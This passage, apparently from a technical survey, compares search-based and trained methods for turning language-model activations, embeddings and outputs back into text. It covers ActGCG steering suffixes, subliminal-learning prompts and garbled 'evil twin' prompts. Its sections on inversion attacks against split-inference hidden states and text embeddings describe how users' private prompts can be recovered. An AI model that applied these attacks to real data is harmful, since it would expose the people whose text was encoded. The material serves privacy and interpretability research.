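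ActGCG's success doesn't contradict the theorem, because its suffixes only had to come near the targets, and only at a handful of positions. A related experiment suggests that the number of positions matters. Akar placed the optimised text before the prompt, so that it could also influence the states at the prompt's own tokens. At strength 2, these prefixes produced German answers for 60.0% of prompts when the target covered only the template tokens, but for 33.3% when it also covered the prompt's tokens.

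### Soft tokens come closer

To find out how much the restriction to real tokens worsens the result, Akar optimised 20 soft tokens against the same loss. The steering strength, which is the factor that multiplies the vector, was 2 in the experiments above.

| Suffix for Gemma 2 2B | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Real tokens | 53.3% | 86.7% |

Restricting the search to real tokens worsens the results a lot at strength 1 but only a little at strength 2. A likely explanation is that real tokens move the activation only part of the way to the target, so setting the target farther away makes up for the shortfall. Soft tokens can get closer to the target and don't need the extra strength.

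The soft solution didn't help find one made of real tokens. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest token in the vocabulary, the model didn't answer any prompt in German.

A closer match isn't always better. On Qwen3-1.7B at strength 2, soft tokens produced German answers for 70.0% of prompts, compared with 96.7% for real tokens, because the model often returned nothing when given soft tokens. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and pushed the states to values the model couldn't decode. If so, real tokens did better because they matched those states less closely.

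### Does the suffix work through the matched states?

The suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes its answer, so later tokens can attend to it directly. It could therefore change the language of the answer without relying on the states that the search matched. Akar ran a relevant experiment, though its purpose was to turn suffixes back into steering vectors. For each prompt, Akar recorded how the suffix changed the states at the template tokens, then removed the suffix and added that change by hand.

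| Vector recovered from the suffixes | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's own | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Average over all 30 prompts | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The recovered vectors restored much of the effect, so the matched states do carry information about the language of the answer. But a prompt's own vector at strength 1 puts back roughly what its suffix had changed, and it worked for only half of the prompts, compared with 86.7% for the suffix itself. Some of the suffix's influence probably takes another route. (Another possible reason is that adding the change in four layers counts part of it more than once, because each layer passes its changes on to the next.)

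The average vector did better than the individual ones at both strengths. Each suffix changes the states in ways unrelated to German, and averaging presumably cancels many of these changes while keeping what the suffixes have in common. For the same reason, averaging over many found texts may estimate a direction better than using any one of them.

### Readable starting points and rewrites

If the vector represents a request for German, the obvious matching text is "Please answer in German". Akar started the search from that sentence instead of the row of x's and got the same success rate on Gemma, 86.7%. Two Qwen models did slightly worse than they had with the x's. Akar concludes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens. The success rate doesn't show whether the plain instruction was already close to the target. Comparing its loss with that of the finished suffix would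 test this directly.

Akar also searched for one suffix that works across 20 prompts, by adding up their losses. The suffix produced German answers for 90.0% of those prompts and 73.3% of 30 new ones. In a variant, a language model rewrote the suffix halfway through the search as fluent text of the same length, and the search continued from that text.

| Shared suffix | Gemma 2 2B, new prompts | Gemma 2 9B |
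|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| Rewritten midway by Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 100% |
| Rewritten midway by GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 100% |

The last column shows how well a suffix found on the 2B model worked on a larger one. The 5.0% comes from the 20 training prompts, and the other two figures come from the new prompts. The suffix that wasn't rewritten depended on peculiarities of the 2B model. The rewritten suffixes worked on both models, as an ordinary instruction would.

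The rewrite raised the success rate without clearly lowering the final distance to the target. The loss jumped after the rewrite, then fell back to about the level of the run without one. Two texts at a similar distance can thus differ considerably in how well they work on new prompts, so the improvement probably comes from something the distance doesn't measure. The rewriting model may have detected a request for German in the jumbled text and made it plainer.

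When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix only after the search had finished, the rewritten version still worked for 70.0% of prompts, so the unreadable suffix must have contained some clue to its effect. Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites never worked.

These figures are all imprecise. With 30 prompts, a success rate of 86.7% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%, and most of the experiments used a single random seed. At strength 1, running the model with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the rate from 53.3% to 70.0%, which Akar considers within the variation between seeds. The thesis covers only two concepts, and for the second, a similarly close activation match changed the model's behaviour less reliably. Akar calls matching the activations "a useful proxy for the behaviour, but not a guarantee of it".

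### Text that stands in for a change inside a model

ActGCG needs the edited states as its target, but a search can also start from text that an altered model writes. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts study datasets that pass on a trait without mentioning it. A "teacher" model is told in its system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) that it loves cats, and it then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats too, an effect known as subliminal learning.

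Their method, SALVE, looks for a system prompt $s$ under which the original model would be most likely to write the teacher's responses $y$ to the queries $x$:

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

The target is therefore a set of outputs, and the loss does not use any activations. If a prompted teacher generated the data, then in theory there should be a single best prompt. The expected loss is a constant plus a measure of how far the model's output probabilities under $s$ differ from the teacher's. This measure is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, by the extension of the injectivity theorem to outputs, almost surely positive for every other prompt.

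SALVE first optimises 128 soft tokens in place of the system prompt. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, rather than rounding the soft tokens to the nearest real tokens, which failed in Akar's experiment. The answers are readable but unreliable, so SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence with a beam search and keeps the versions with the lowest loss on the numbers.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with four animals and five runs for each. SALVE's prompts named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs, and GCG's never did. GCG's prompts were gibberish, but they fit the data better than Qwen's default system prompt, with a loss of 0.470 compared with 0.516. The loss was 0.437 for SALVE's prompts and 0.410 for the teacher's own prompt. GCG's prompts had almost no effect on the model's stated favourite animal, so a text can match part of a target without capturing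 the trait that produced it.

The experiment closest to ActGCG replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector, added at every token in several layers. SALVE then searched for text that could replace this internal edit, using only the numbers that the edited model wrote. In tests with nine animals and three models, its prompts sometimes named the animal, but Hu and colleagues found SALVE much less reliable than with prompted teachers, and the successful prompts were less fluent. SALVE tended to do better when the data affected the student more strongly.

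The theory no longer guarantees a solution, because no prompt produced the edited activation. The closest match may still be poor, and it need not describe the edit. In about a third of the runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but returned another with a lower loss. Hu and colleagues infer that a more generic prompt can fit the activation better than one that names the trait, so a stronger search for the lowest loss wouldn't have helped in those runs.

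## Search compared with trained inverters

A search starts from scratch for each new target. A trained inverter learns from a large set of texts and their activations, and can then write a text for a new activation in a single pass. Its training also makes it more likely to produce some texts than others, which helps with ordinary prose and causes errors with unusual text.

### How an inverter learns

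The inverter is a second language model. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that it gives each text $t$ a high probability when it receives the activation $h(t)$, by maximising

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(t \mid h(t))$$

The second model takes a sequence of token embeddings as input, so a small network, often called an adapter, first converts the activation into a few soft tokens. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains only the adapter and leaves the language model unchanged. Its inverter recovers roughly half of the tokens in a 16-token Wikipedia passage from the passage's last-token state. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, it reached 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Gemma 7B.

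The best-known inverter, vec2text, works on text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, which search engines use to find documents with similar meanings. It comes from a model trained to produce such vectors rather than from inside an ordinary language model, but the inverse problem has the same form. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the training as a way of amortising the search, because the researcher does most of the computation once and the inverter's weights store the result.

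The first guess is rarely exact. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, it had a token overlap of 67 out of 100 with the original, but it never matched a whole passage. Morris and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the corrector, and used the two together:

1. The inverter writes a first guess from the target.
2. The embedding model computes the guess's own embedding.
3. The corrector receives the target, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a new guess.
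4. If the new guess is closer to the target, it replaces the old one, and the procedure returns to step 2.

In one example, the original text gives the painter Nabo Gass's birth as 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, with a cosine of 0.85 to the target. The second had 18 August 1954 in "Egeland", with a cosine of 0.99. The third was right except for a comma, and the fourth was exact.

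Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery from 0% to 40.6%, and keeping several guesses in each round raised it to 92.0%. The corrector relies heavily on the embedding of its own guess. In a separate test, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without that input, and it recovered 4.2% of passages after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal version. The corrector did almost as well starting from random tokens as from the inverter's guess.

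Vec2text is thus partly a search method itself. The widest beam that Morris and colleagues tried held eight guesses, which means scoring up to 64 candidates per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. A typical GCG run of 300 steps tests about 154,000. The corrector needs fewer candidates because it is trained to propose changes that are likely to help.

Accuracy drops quickly as the text gets longer. For an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and got slightly lower results. After one round of correction, token overlap was 79, compared with 80 originally, for the Wikipedia passages and 71, compared with 77 originally, for the OpenAI model.

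### Tests on the hidden states of large models

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Tian Dong and colleagues tried both search and trained inverters on hidden states. They considered a service that splits a model between a user's device and a server, where the server receives the hidden states at every position.

Their simpler search adjusts a soft token at each position until the hidden states match the target, then picks the nearest real tokens. It fails in deeper layers because the gradients grow too large, reaching around $10^{12}$ at layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. A second version builds each soft token from a fixed set of basis vectors and limits the range of its entries. For Llama 3 8B, this leaves about 4,000 numbers to adjust per token, compared with 128,000 when mixing the whole vocabulary. The inverter combines an adapter with T5-base, a small model often used for translation, and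 learns to translate hidden states into text.

The results for short instructions are below. Token F1 measures how much two texts' tokens overlap, and a score of 100 means that they share all their tokens.

| Method | Target model and layer | Exact recovery | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, simple version | Llama 2 7B, layer 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| Search, simple version | Llama 2 7B, layer 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
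| Search, basis vectors | Llama 2 7B, layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Search, basis vectors | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Search, basis vectors | Llama 2 7B, layer 32 (last) | 4.0% | 56.0 |
| Inverter | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 61.4% | 96.9 |

The inverter did much better at the middle layer, but it was tested on a different model and on texts from the same collection as its training texts. On longer prompts from two other collections, its exact recovery fell to 13.0% (average length 89 tokens) and 0% (177 tokens).

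For long prompts, the two methods can be compared on the same models and collections, again at the middle layer. Dong and colleagues used questions to mental health counsellors and coding problems, and measured token F1:

| Target model | Text | Search | Inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Counselling questions | 97.9 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Coding problems | at least 92 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Counselling questions | 88.3 | 90.8 |

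The comparison is still uneven. The search results for the 8B model use the search's best settings and the 25 longest prompts in each collection, while the inverter was tested on the 100 longest. The inverter was trained on only about 9,500 prompts, on general topics, and for the coding problems it was trained on states from Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3. The search result for the 70B model probably comes from only four prompts. Dong and colleagues show the progress of four runs, one of which went wrong and ended at 72.9. If the other three averaged about 93.5, the four runs would match both the reported mean and its standard error of 5.2.

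These differences alone probably do not explain the large gap on code, because the 70B inverter, which was trained on the right model's states, also scored much lower on coding problems (60.4) than on counselling questions. Neither method has a clear lead on the counselling questions, which are more like the inverter's training data.

These figures also understate what a search can do with the state at every position. SIPIT recovers one token at a time and made no errors in its tests. Dong and colleagues' search adjusts all positions together and is faster on long texts. SIPIT took about 55 seconds per token on Llama 3.1 8B, so it would need about 63 hours for the longest prompt Dong and colleagues tested, which had 4,112 tokens. Their search recovered that prompt with a token F1 of 86.9.

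### Two kinds of mistake

Dong and colleagues compared the errors and found that the search had inserted stray tokens from other languages, such as Russian and Korean, and had turned the date "2/2/2017" into "två017". It also wrote "boyfriend" instead of "friend", because the embedding of "boyfriend" was the closest to the optimised soft token, while that of "friend" was third closest.

The inverter's texts contained no such noise, but they sometimes left out whole sentences, usually from the middle or end. These omissions are harder to notice than a Swedish word in an English date because the remaining text still reads well. The inverter's errors were easier to see on a table written in SQL, a database language, where it filled the gaps with a placeholder for unknown text.

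Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. The probability that a text $t$ produced the target $a^*$ is

$$p(t \mid a^*) \propto p(a^* \mid t)\, p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is how common the text is, which an inverter learns from its training data. In principle the first factor decides the matter, because almost no other text produces exactly the same state. But an inverter can't read the state with perfect precision. Suppose that the original text was "take 57 mg daily", and that the inverter treats the state as three times stronger evidence for "57" than for "50". If "50 mg" is 20 times as common in its training data, it will give "50" a probability of 20/23, or 87%. A search that only minimises distance doesn't use $p(t)$, so it will prefer "57" if it tries that token.

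In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on three embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health questions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The health questions may have been easy because many follow patterns like "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes point out that they did not test the inverter without the target embedding or with the wrong one, so it isn't clear how much of the text it could have guessed from its training alone.

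The choice of test texts can have an even larger effect. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) describes an attack on the hidden states of GPT-2 that recovered every token of clinical notes written from a template, but only 64.9% of the tokens in code and 63.3% in Wikipedia text. A template makes many tokens predictable before the attack begins, so the paper compares each score with a baseline for the same type of text.

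### The comparison with SODA

Search beat a trained inverter by the widest margin in Skapars and colleagues' test of SODA and GCG on random texts of one to ten tokens. From the same small model's next-token scores, SODA recovered 79.5% of the texts exactly, PEZ 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and the trained inverter 3.9%.

Random tokens are the hardest case for an inverter, because $p(t)$ doesn't help it predict them. The inverter also had only 60 million parameters and at most 400,000 training examples. Unlike the search, it made a single guess and didn't check or correct it. Vec2text never recovered a whole passage on its first guess either.

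Skapars and colleagues trained inverters to work from 25 tokens of the model's output instead of its scores, and the results depended heavily on the training data. An inverter trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of new stories. One trained on Reddit comments recovered 8.9% of the same stories, and one trained on random tokens recovered 1.5%. None recovered more than 0.5% of random inputs.

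SODA's target was an output, but part of the result probably carries over to hidden states. A model computes its next-token scores by multiplying the last token's final state, after some rescaling, by a fixed matrix:

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

This model computes 50,257 scores from the 768 numbers in $h$. With far more scores than unknowns, the scores normally determine $h$, so a text that reproduces either also reproduces the other. SODA's task is therefore close to inverting the last token's state at the last layer, although a loss on the states would weigh errors differently and might be easier or harder to minimise.

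The result is weaker evidence about states in the middle of a model, and it is no evidence about features, because features have no original text to recover.

### Access to the model

A gradient-based search needs the model's weights. *What Does the Server See?* (2026), which attacks hidden states by adjusting soft tokens, assumes that the server has all the weights. Training an inverter requires only pairs of texts and activations. Anyone who can submit texts to the model and record the resulting activations can collect these pairs.

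Search works poorly when its weights differ even slightly from those of the model that produced the target states. Dong and colleagues used the weights of Llama 3 8B to search for counselling questions from the states of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, and got a token F1 of only 27.5. Training Llama 3 to imitate the newer model's states raised the score to 30.8. An inverter did much better with the reverse mismatch, scoring 78.6 on the states of Llama 3 after training on those of Llama 3.1.

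Noise also disrupts search more than it disrupts a trained inverter. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the states as a defence, their search recovered nothing meaningful at any noise level they tested, but the inverter still worked when the noise was mild enough to leave the model useful. A search looks for a text that reproduces the target's exact values, so an error in those values can lead it to a different text. An inverter is less sensitive to such errors because it has learned a looser relation between states and texts.

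### Checking a guess by re-encoding

Re-encoding, the second step of Vec2text, can also serve as a final check on any method. The researcher runs the proposed text $\hat{t}$ through the model and measures $\lVert h(\hat{t}) - a^* \rVert$, which does not require the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski found that when the target consists of the states at every position, this distance differs by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries. The check is especially useful for an inverter, whose mistakes are hard to spot by reading.

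A close match doesn't confirm the details of a text. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine of 0.99 with the target but gave the wrong day and place of birth. An exact match with a whole state is much stronger evidence, because the injectivity theorem implies that no other text should produce that state.

When a target contains less information, an input that reproduces it exactly may still not be the original. Skapars and colleagues measured how often this happened with SODA, using original inputs of at most three tokens and the text the model generated in response as the target.

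| Length of the output to match | Matching inputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 98.2% |
| 5 tokens | 78.6% |
| 25 tokens | 15.0% |
| 50 tokens | 0% |

When SODA also had the model's two highest next-token scores, it needed only one output token to reach a 0% error rate. The value of one feature is more like the first row of the table, since a vast number of texts share that value.

Re-encoding confirms that a text produces the target, but it doesn't test an interpretation of the target. The garbled strings that strongly activate Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron all pass the check, but finding out whether the neuron responds to examples, odd punctuation or both requires testing other texts.

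### A language model proposes and the target scores

Some methods use a language model to suggest plausible text and the target to choose among the suggestions, as beam search does for features. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, apply this idea to text embeddings. Their method, ZSinvert, is "zero-shot" because it needs no inverter trained for the particular embedding model. It has three stages:

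1. Give a language model the prompt "tell me a story" and run a beam search with 30 partial texts and 30 extensions of each, scored by how close their embeddings are to the target.
2. Repeat the search with a prompt that asks for a sentence similar to the best text so far.
3. Give the results to a correction model, which guesses the original text. Use its guess in the next round of stage 2.

The method needs no gradients, so it works on an embedding model available only through an online service. The correction model needs training only once, on attempts to recover 400 documents. Training took ten minutes on one GPU, and the same correction model works for other embedding models.

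Given the embedding of an email congratulating someone on a promotion to managing director, the search without correction produced a text that began "Dear congratulations regarding promotion + Personal MD-mentioned". The wording is clumsy but reveals what the email was about. GPT-4 was asked only whether each reconstruction revealed any information about the email, and it judged that more than 80% did for every embedding model.

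The correction stage had opposite effects on the two measures of success:

| Embedding model | Token F1, before and after correction | Cosine with the target, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.8, 54.4 | 0.94, 0.87 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0, 50.4 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| GTE | 38.1, 52.9 | 0.97, 0.94 |
| Contriever | 59.0, 59.5 | 0.90, 0.81 |

For all four models, the corrected texts shared more tokens with the originals, but their embeddings were farther from the target. Someone who re-encoded both versions and kept the closer one would usually have kept the one with fewer correct words. Zhang and colleagues say the cosine similarity is lower because the correction model doesn't receive the target embedding. The higher overlap may come partly from that model's training, since its 400 training documents belong to the same collection as the test passages and probably share many typical phrases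 with them.

Morris and colleagues found that texts with a higher cosine similarity were more accurate, and that very few texts had a high cosine similarity but little overlap with the original. However, they measured this only on texts that vec2text generated. Its training keeps its output close to normal prose, where similar embeddings usually mean similar wording. A search that maximises cosine similarity can also reach texts unlike normal prose, for which the relationship is weaker.

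### Cost over many targets

If training an inverter costs $C$, and each target costs $s$ to search and $g$ to invert with the trained model, the inverter becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{C}{s - g}$$

targets. Vec2text's slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. ZSinvert needs about 90 seconds per passage on one GPU. If we ignore $g$ and the differences between the GPUs, the inverter pays off after about 7,700 passages. For somebody with a single embedding, a search makes more sense, while for a leaked database with a million of them an inverter would be far cheaper, as well as more accurate.

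The answer changes if the limit is the number of queries to the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues say that ZSinvert needs far fewer queries than vec2text, which requires 5 million for its training set. But ZSinvert scores 900 candidates for each token it adds, or about 260,000 for nine rounds on a 32-token passage. At that rate, it would match vec2text's 5 million queries after about 19 passages. If we also count the guesses on which vec2text's corrector trains, vec2text's total is 10 million, which ZSinvert would reach after about 38 passages. In 2023, 5 million queries of 70 tokens each cost about $35, so computing time is likely to matter more than the number of queries.

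For hidden states, the break-even point can come after far fewer inversions. The adapter in *Rep2Text* took seven hours to train on two GPUs. SODA's longest searches on a model with 3 billion parameters took 24.7 minutes each, so 34 of them would use the same 14 GPU-hours. However, the adapter recovers about half of a 16-token text, while SODA either recovers a shorter text exactly or fails.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can generate as many pairs of text and hidden states as they like to train an inverter. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used 2.68 million pairs for an inverter that works from a single state of Llama 3.2 1B. Zhao and colleagues found that more data kept improving their inverter up to 640,000 passages, although the last doubling helped less. But each of their adapters covers only one layer of one model, so comparing all 32 layers of Llama 3.1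 8B would require 32 adapters, or about 450 GPU-hours of training. Someone running a search can switch to another layer by changing the target.

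## Unreadable text that works like a readable prompt

Token searches often return strings that look like noise, unlike trained inverters, which usually write readable prose. A model can still respond to these strings predictably. For example, ActGCG's unreadable suffixes made a model answer in German almost as reliably as the steering vector they imitated. Several groups have studied how such prompts work.

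Most studies of unreadable prompts match a model's outputs, and their results apply only partly to hidden states. Prompts that lead to the same responses usually have similar states at the last layer, but their states in earlier layers can be very different. So a search for text that reproduces a readable prompt's middle-layer state might never find an unreadable prompt that leads to the same responses.

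### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that have nearly the same effect as a given readable one. They gave an instruction $p^*$ to Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and collected 100 responses. They then used GCG to search for a prompt $p$ that makes those responses as probable as possible. To compare the two prompts, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

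$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a response to the original instruction. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. Like SALVE, the search needs the responses but not the instruction that produced them.

For comparison, GPT-4 read the same responses and guessed the instruction. One set of prompts looked like this:

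| Source | Prompt | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Evil twin | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 3.7 means a typical response is about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the original. After GPT-4's question, it is about 270 million times less probable. These factors build up over the whole response, so in a 100-token response each token is on average about 4% less probable after the twin and 18% less probable after GPT-4's question.

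The twin is also less garbled than it looks. "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the string contains "two ways", which GPT-4 left out.

Across 100 instructions, the twins came closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses in about 92% of cases when the search started from GPT-4's guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The comparison also favored GCG, which scored many candidates, while GPT-4 made one guess and got no feedback on it. The result shows that garbled text can closely imitate an instruction, but not that models respond better to garbled text, and the best prompt is still the original, which is an ordinary sentence.

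A simpler explanation for the garbling is that nothing in the loss rewards readable text, and that garbled strings vastly outnumber sentences. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, put this in terms of Bayes' rule: a plain search considers how probable the answer is after a question, but not how probable the question itself is. They sample questions according to the product of the two probabilities, by making small random edits to a readable question and accepting or rejecting each edit according to how it changes the product. They tested this on 371 answers with a small Llama model. A language model acting as judge preferred their question to those from three token searches in 329 cases, and the answers were only slightly less probable than after the original questions. (The token searches began with random tokens. GCG did much better with a readable start and a fluency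 penalty.)

A readable prompt can still be the wrong one, because many questions can have the same short answer. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about Wimbledon titles, but the sampled one was about an award in 2018.

### Shuffling and replacing a twin's tokens

If a twin works only as a bag of keywords, the order of its tokens shouldn't matter. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of twins and originals and compared how much the responses changed. Shuffling affected the original more than the twin in essentially every pair for Pythia models and in 97% of pairs for Phi-2. There was no clear difference for Vicuna, and for Mistral 7B shuffling usually affected the twin more.

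They also suspected that only a few meaningful tokens in a twin matter. To test this, they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. This generally did more damage in twins than in the original prompts, so even the strange-looking tokens contribute. The difference may arise because the search chose every token to lower the loss, whereas an ordinary sentence contains words, such as "the", that have little effect on the model's output.

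Twins found on Vicuna also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original instruction, and gave its top mark to 71 out of 100 responses from Vicuna, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. But answering the instruction is much easier than reproducing the probabilities of whole responses.

### Garbled passages that models can answer questions about

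Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled text from which a model can reconstruct the original. For an original text $S$, they look for the string

$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

where $M$ ranges over two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and $t$ over instructions such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The search starts from the words of $S$ in random order with exclamation marks mixed in, and then swaps tokens as GCG does.

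In one of the original prompts, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The garbled version contains all three numbers and the words "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", scattered among fragments such as "algebra dinner!".

Duan and colleagues then gave models the garbled passages with questions in plain English. One set of 100 passages states invented facts about companies and people that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other consists of 100 fairly easy maths problems. Five models that had played no part in the search kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the maths problems. The averages for these five models were:

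| Passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled text from the search | 80% | 54% |

The middle row is the starting point of the search, which accounts for much of the result. Given an invented company's name next to "packaging initiative", a model can often identify what the company launched, regardless of word order. The search then added about 26 percentage points on each set.

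The five models include GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so the garbled text can't depend on something peculiar to Mistral's or Vicuna's weights. It might still transfer simply because all of these models have learned the word "starfish". Performance dropped considerably when Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search.

Another baseline, which keeps only the most influential 70% of the original's tokens, scored between 12% and 25% on the maths problems, well below the garbled text. The shuffled passages are the fairer comparison, because this baseline can delete information needed to answer the question. In the problem about Carly, for example, it drops the number 14, without which no reader could work out the answer.

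Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled text. They took 1,000 examples of instructions with good answers and garbled only the instructions. Models trained on these did about as well as models trained on the readable versions, winning between 47% and 52% of direct comparisons. On a second benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8% after training on garbled instructions, 76.0% after readable ones and 62.7% after random tokens. The garbled instructions must therefore have contained some information about which answer belonged to which request.

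### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed optimised prompts token by token. They used GCG to search for ten-token prompts that each make Pythia-6.9B write an exact continuation of about eight tokens, and kept the 208 that succeeded. Their main findings concern four kinds of token.

The last token matters most. It can rarely be removed or replaced without changing the prompt's effect, and it usually leads naturally into the continuation. For example, one garbled prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends in "they", and the model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair that is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

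In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be removed without changing the continuation, probably because the search had to use ten tokens even when fewer would have been enough. Melamed and colleagues had found that almost every token was important, but they measured importance with a divergence that also detects small shifts in probability that leave the most likely continuation unchanged.

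The remaining tokens are fillers and keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried replacing each token with each of 10,000 common ones. Many unrelated tokens can replace a filler without changing the continuation, although deleting the filler does change it. Only a few can replace a keyword, and these are often related to it in meaning, as "Iran" is to "Tehran". Some replacements changed the continuation in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", a clause about the largest city in Arizona became one about the largest city in Canada. But this is only a tendency. In 59% of the cases where a single word of the continuation changed, the new word was closer in meaning to the replacement than the old word was.

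Token order also mattered. Shuffling all the tokens in the unreadable prompts reduced the overlap with the original continuation to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or to 0.06 when the last token stayed in place. The corresponding figures for natural prompts were 0.02 and 0.03. In natural prompts, 61% of the tokens could also be removed without changing the continuation. In these respects, the model handles garbled and ordinary text similarly.

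Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the evil-twin method to 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, and to a small model trained on children's stories, whose tokens are whole words. Nouns were the largest group of tokens in the twins. In models without chat training, the single most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end. Natural prompts show both patterns too, but the twins use tokens that are rarer in the training data. The researchers suggest that these rarer tokens may have a stronger effect during the search because the model has learned less about them.

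Some of these twins have little visible connection to the original. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search returned a list beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ending "waved glanced dancers." Removing "Tom" from the original greatly changes the output. The twin also contains "Tom", but its most influential tokens are the full stop, "Bee" and "dancers".

### Different internal paths to similar outputs

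In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared the units that different prompts activate in the feed-forward networks of two OPT models. The prompts were designed to elicit facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The three types of prompt were text written by people, text found by AutoPrompt, and soft tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

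The two types of prompt also gave different answers, but this doesn't seem to explain why they activated different units. In the larger model, AutoPrompt's prompts were right 46% of the time and the human ones 29%. Among human prompts, agreement in the answers correlated with overlap in the units at 0.60 or higher. Between human prompts and AutoPrompt's, the correlation was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one. Two prompts of different types could thus agree on the answers while activating largely different units.

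Kervadec and colleagues also suggest that only natural prompts use properly linguistic units, because the units typical of machine-made prompts respond to code fragments and odd symbols. The evidence for AutoPrompt's prompts comes from only four units in each model. The overlap between prompt types was somewhat higher in the larger model, so the separation may shrink with scale.

In their later paper, Melamed and colleagues compared twins and originals layer by layer. They converted the last token's state at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if it were the final state, and measured the divergence between the two prompts' probabilities. In chat models, the divergence was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell sharply in the last few. The conversion is crude for early layers, whose states aren't yet in the form the output step uses, so the early similarity may mean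 little. The late convergence is expected, since the prompts were chosen to have matching outputs.

A simple classifier also distinguished twins from natural prompts with high accuracy using only a few entries of the last token's state, possibly because twins tend to end in unusual tokens. When the researchers set the most distinctive entries to zero, the twins' outputs mostly degraded no more than those of natural prompts, so the entries that identify a twin are not necessarily the ones that make it work.

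### Hidden content or another route

The garbled text may carry the content of the original in a form that people can't easily read, or it may produce the same output in some other way.

The first reading fits the garbled passages best. A model can't answer questions about an invented company unless the passage contains information about that company. When asked to translate the passages back, models reproduced the original exactly in 56% of cases for the invented facts and 66% for the maths problems, although the search selected for this ability. The Hungarian "two" and the sensible effects of replacing "Phoenix" also support this reading. Models can evidently understand text despite a good deal of damage. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that they recover the meaning of words with scrambled letters gradually over successive layers.

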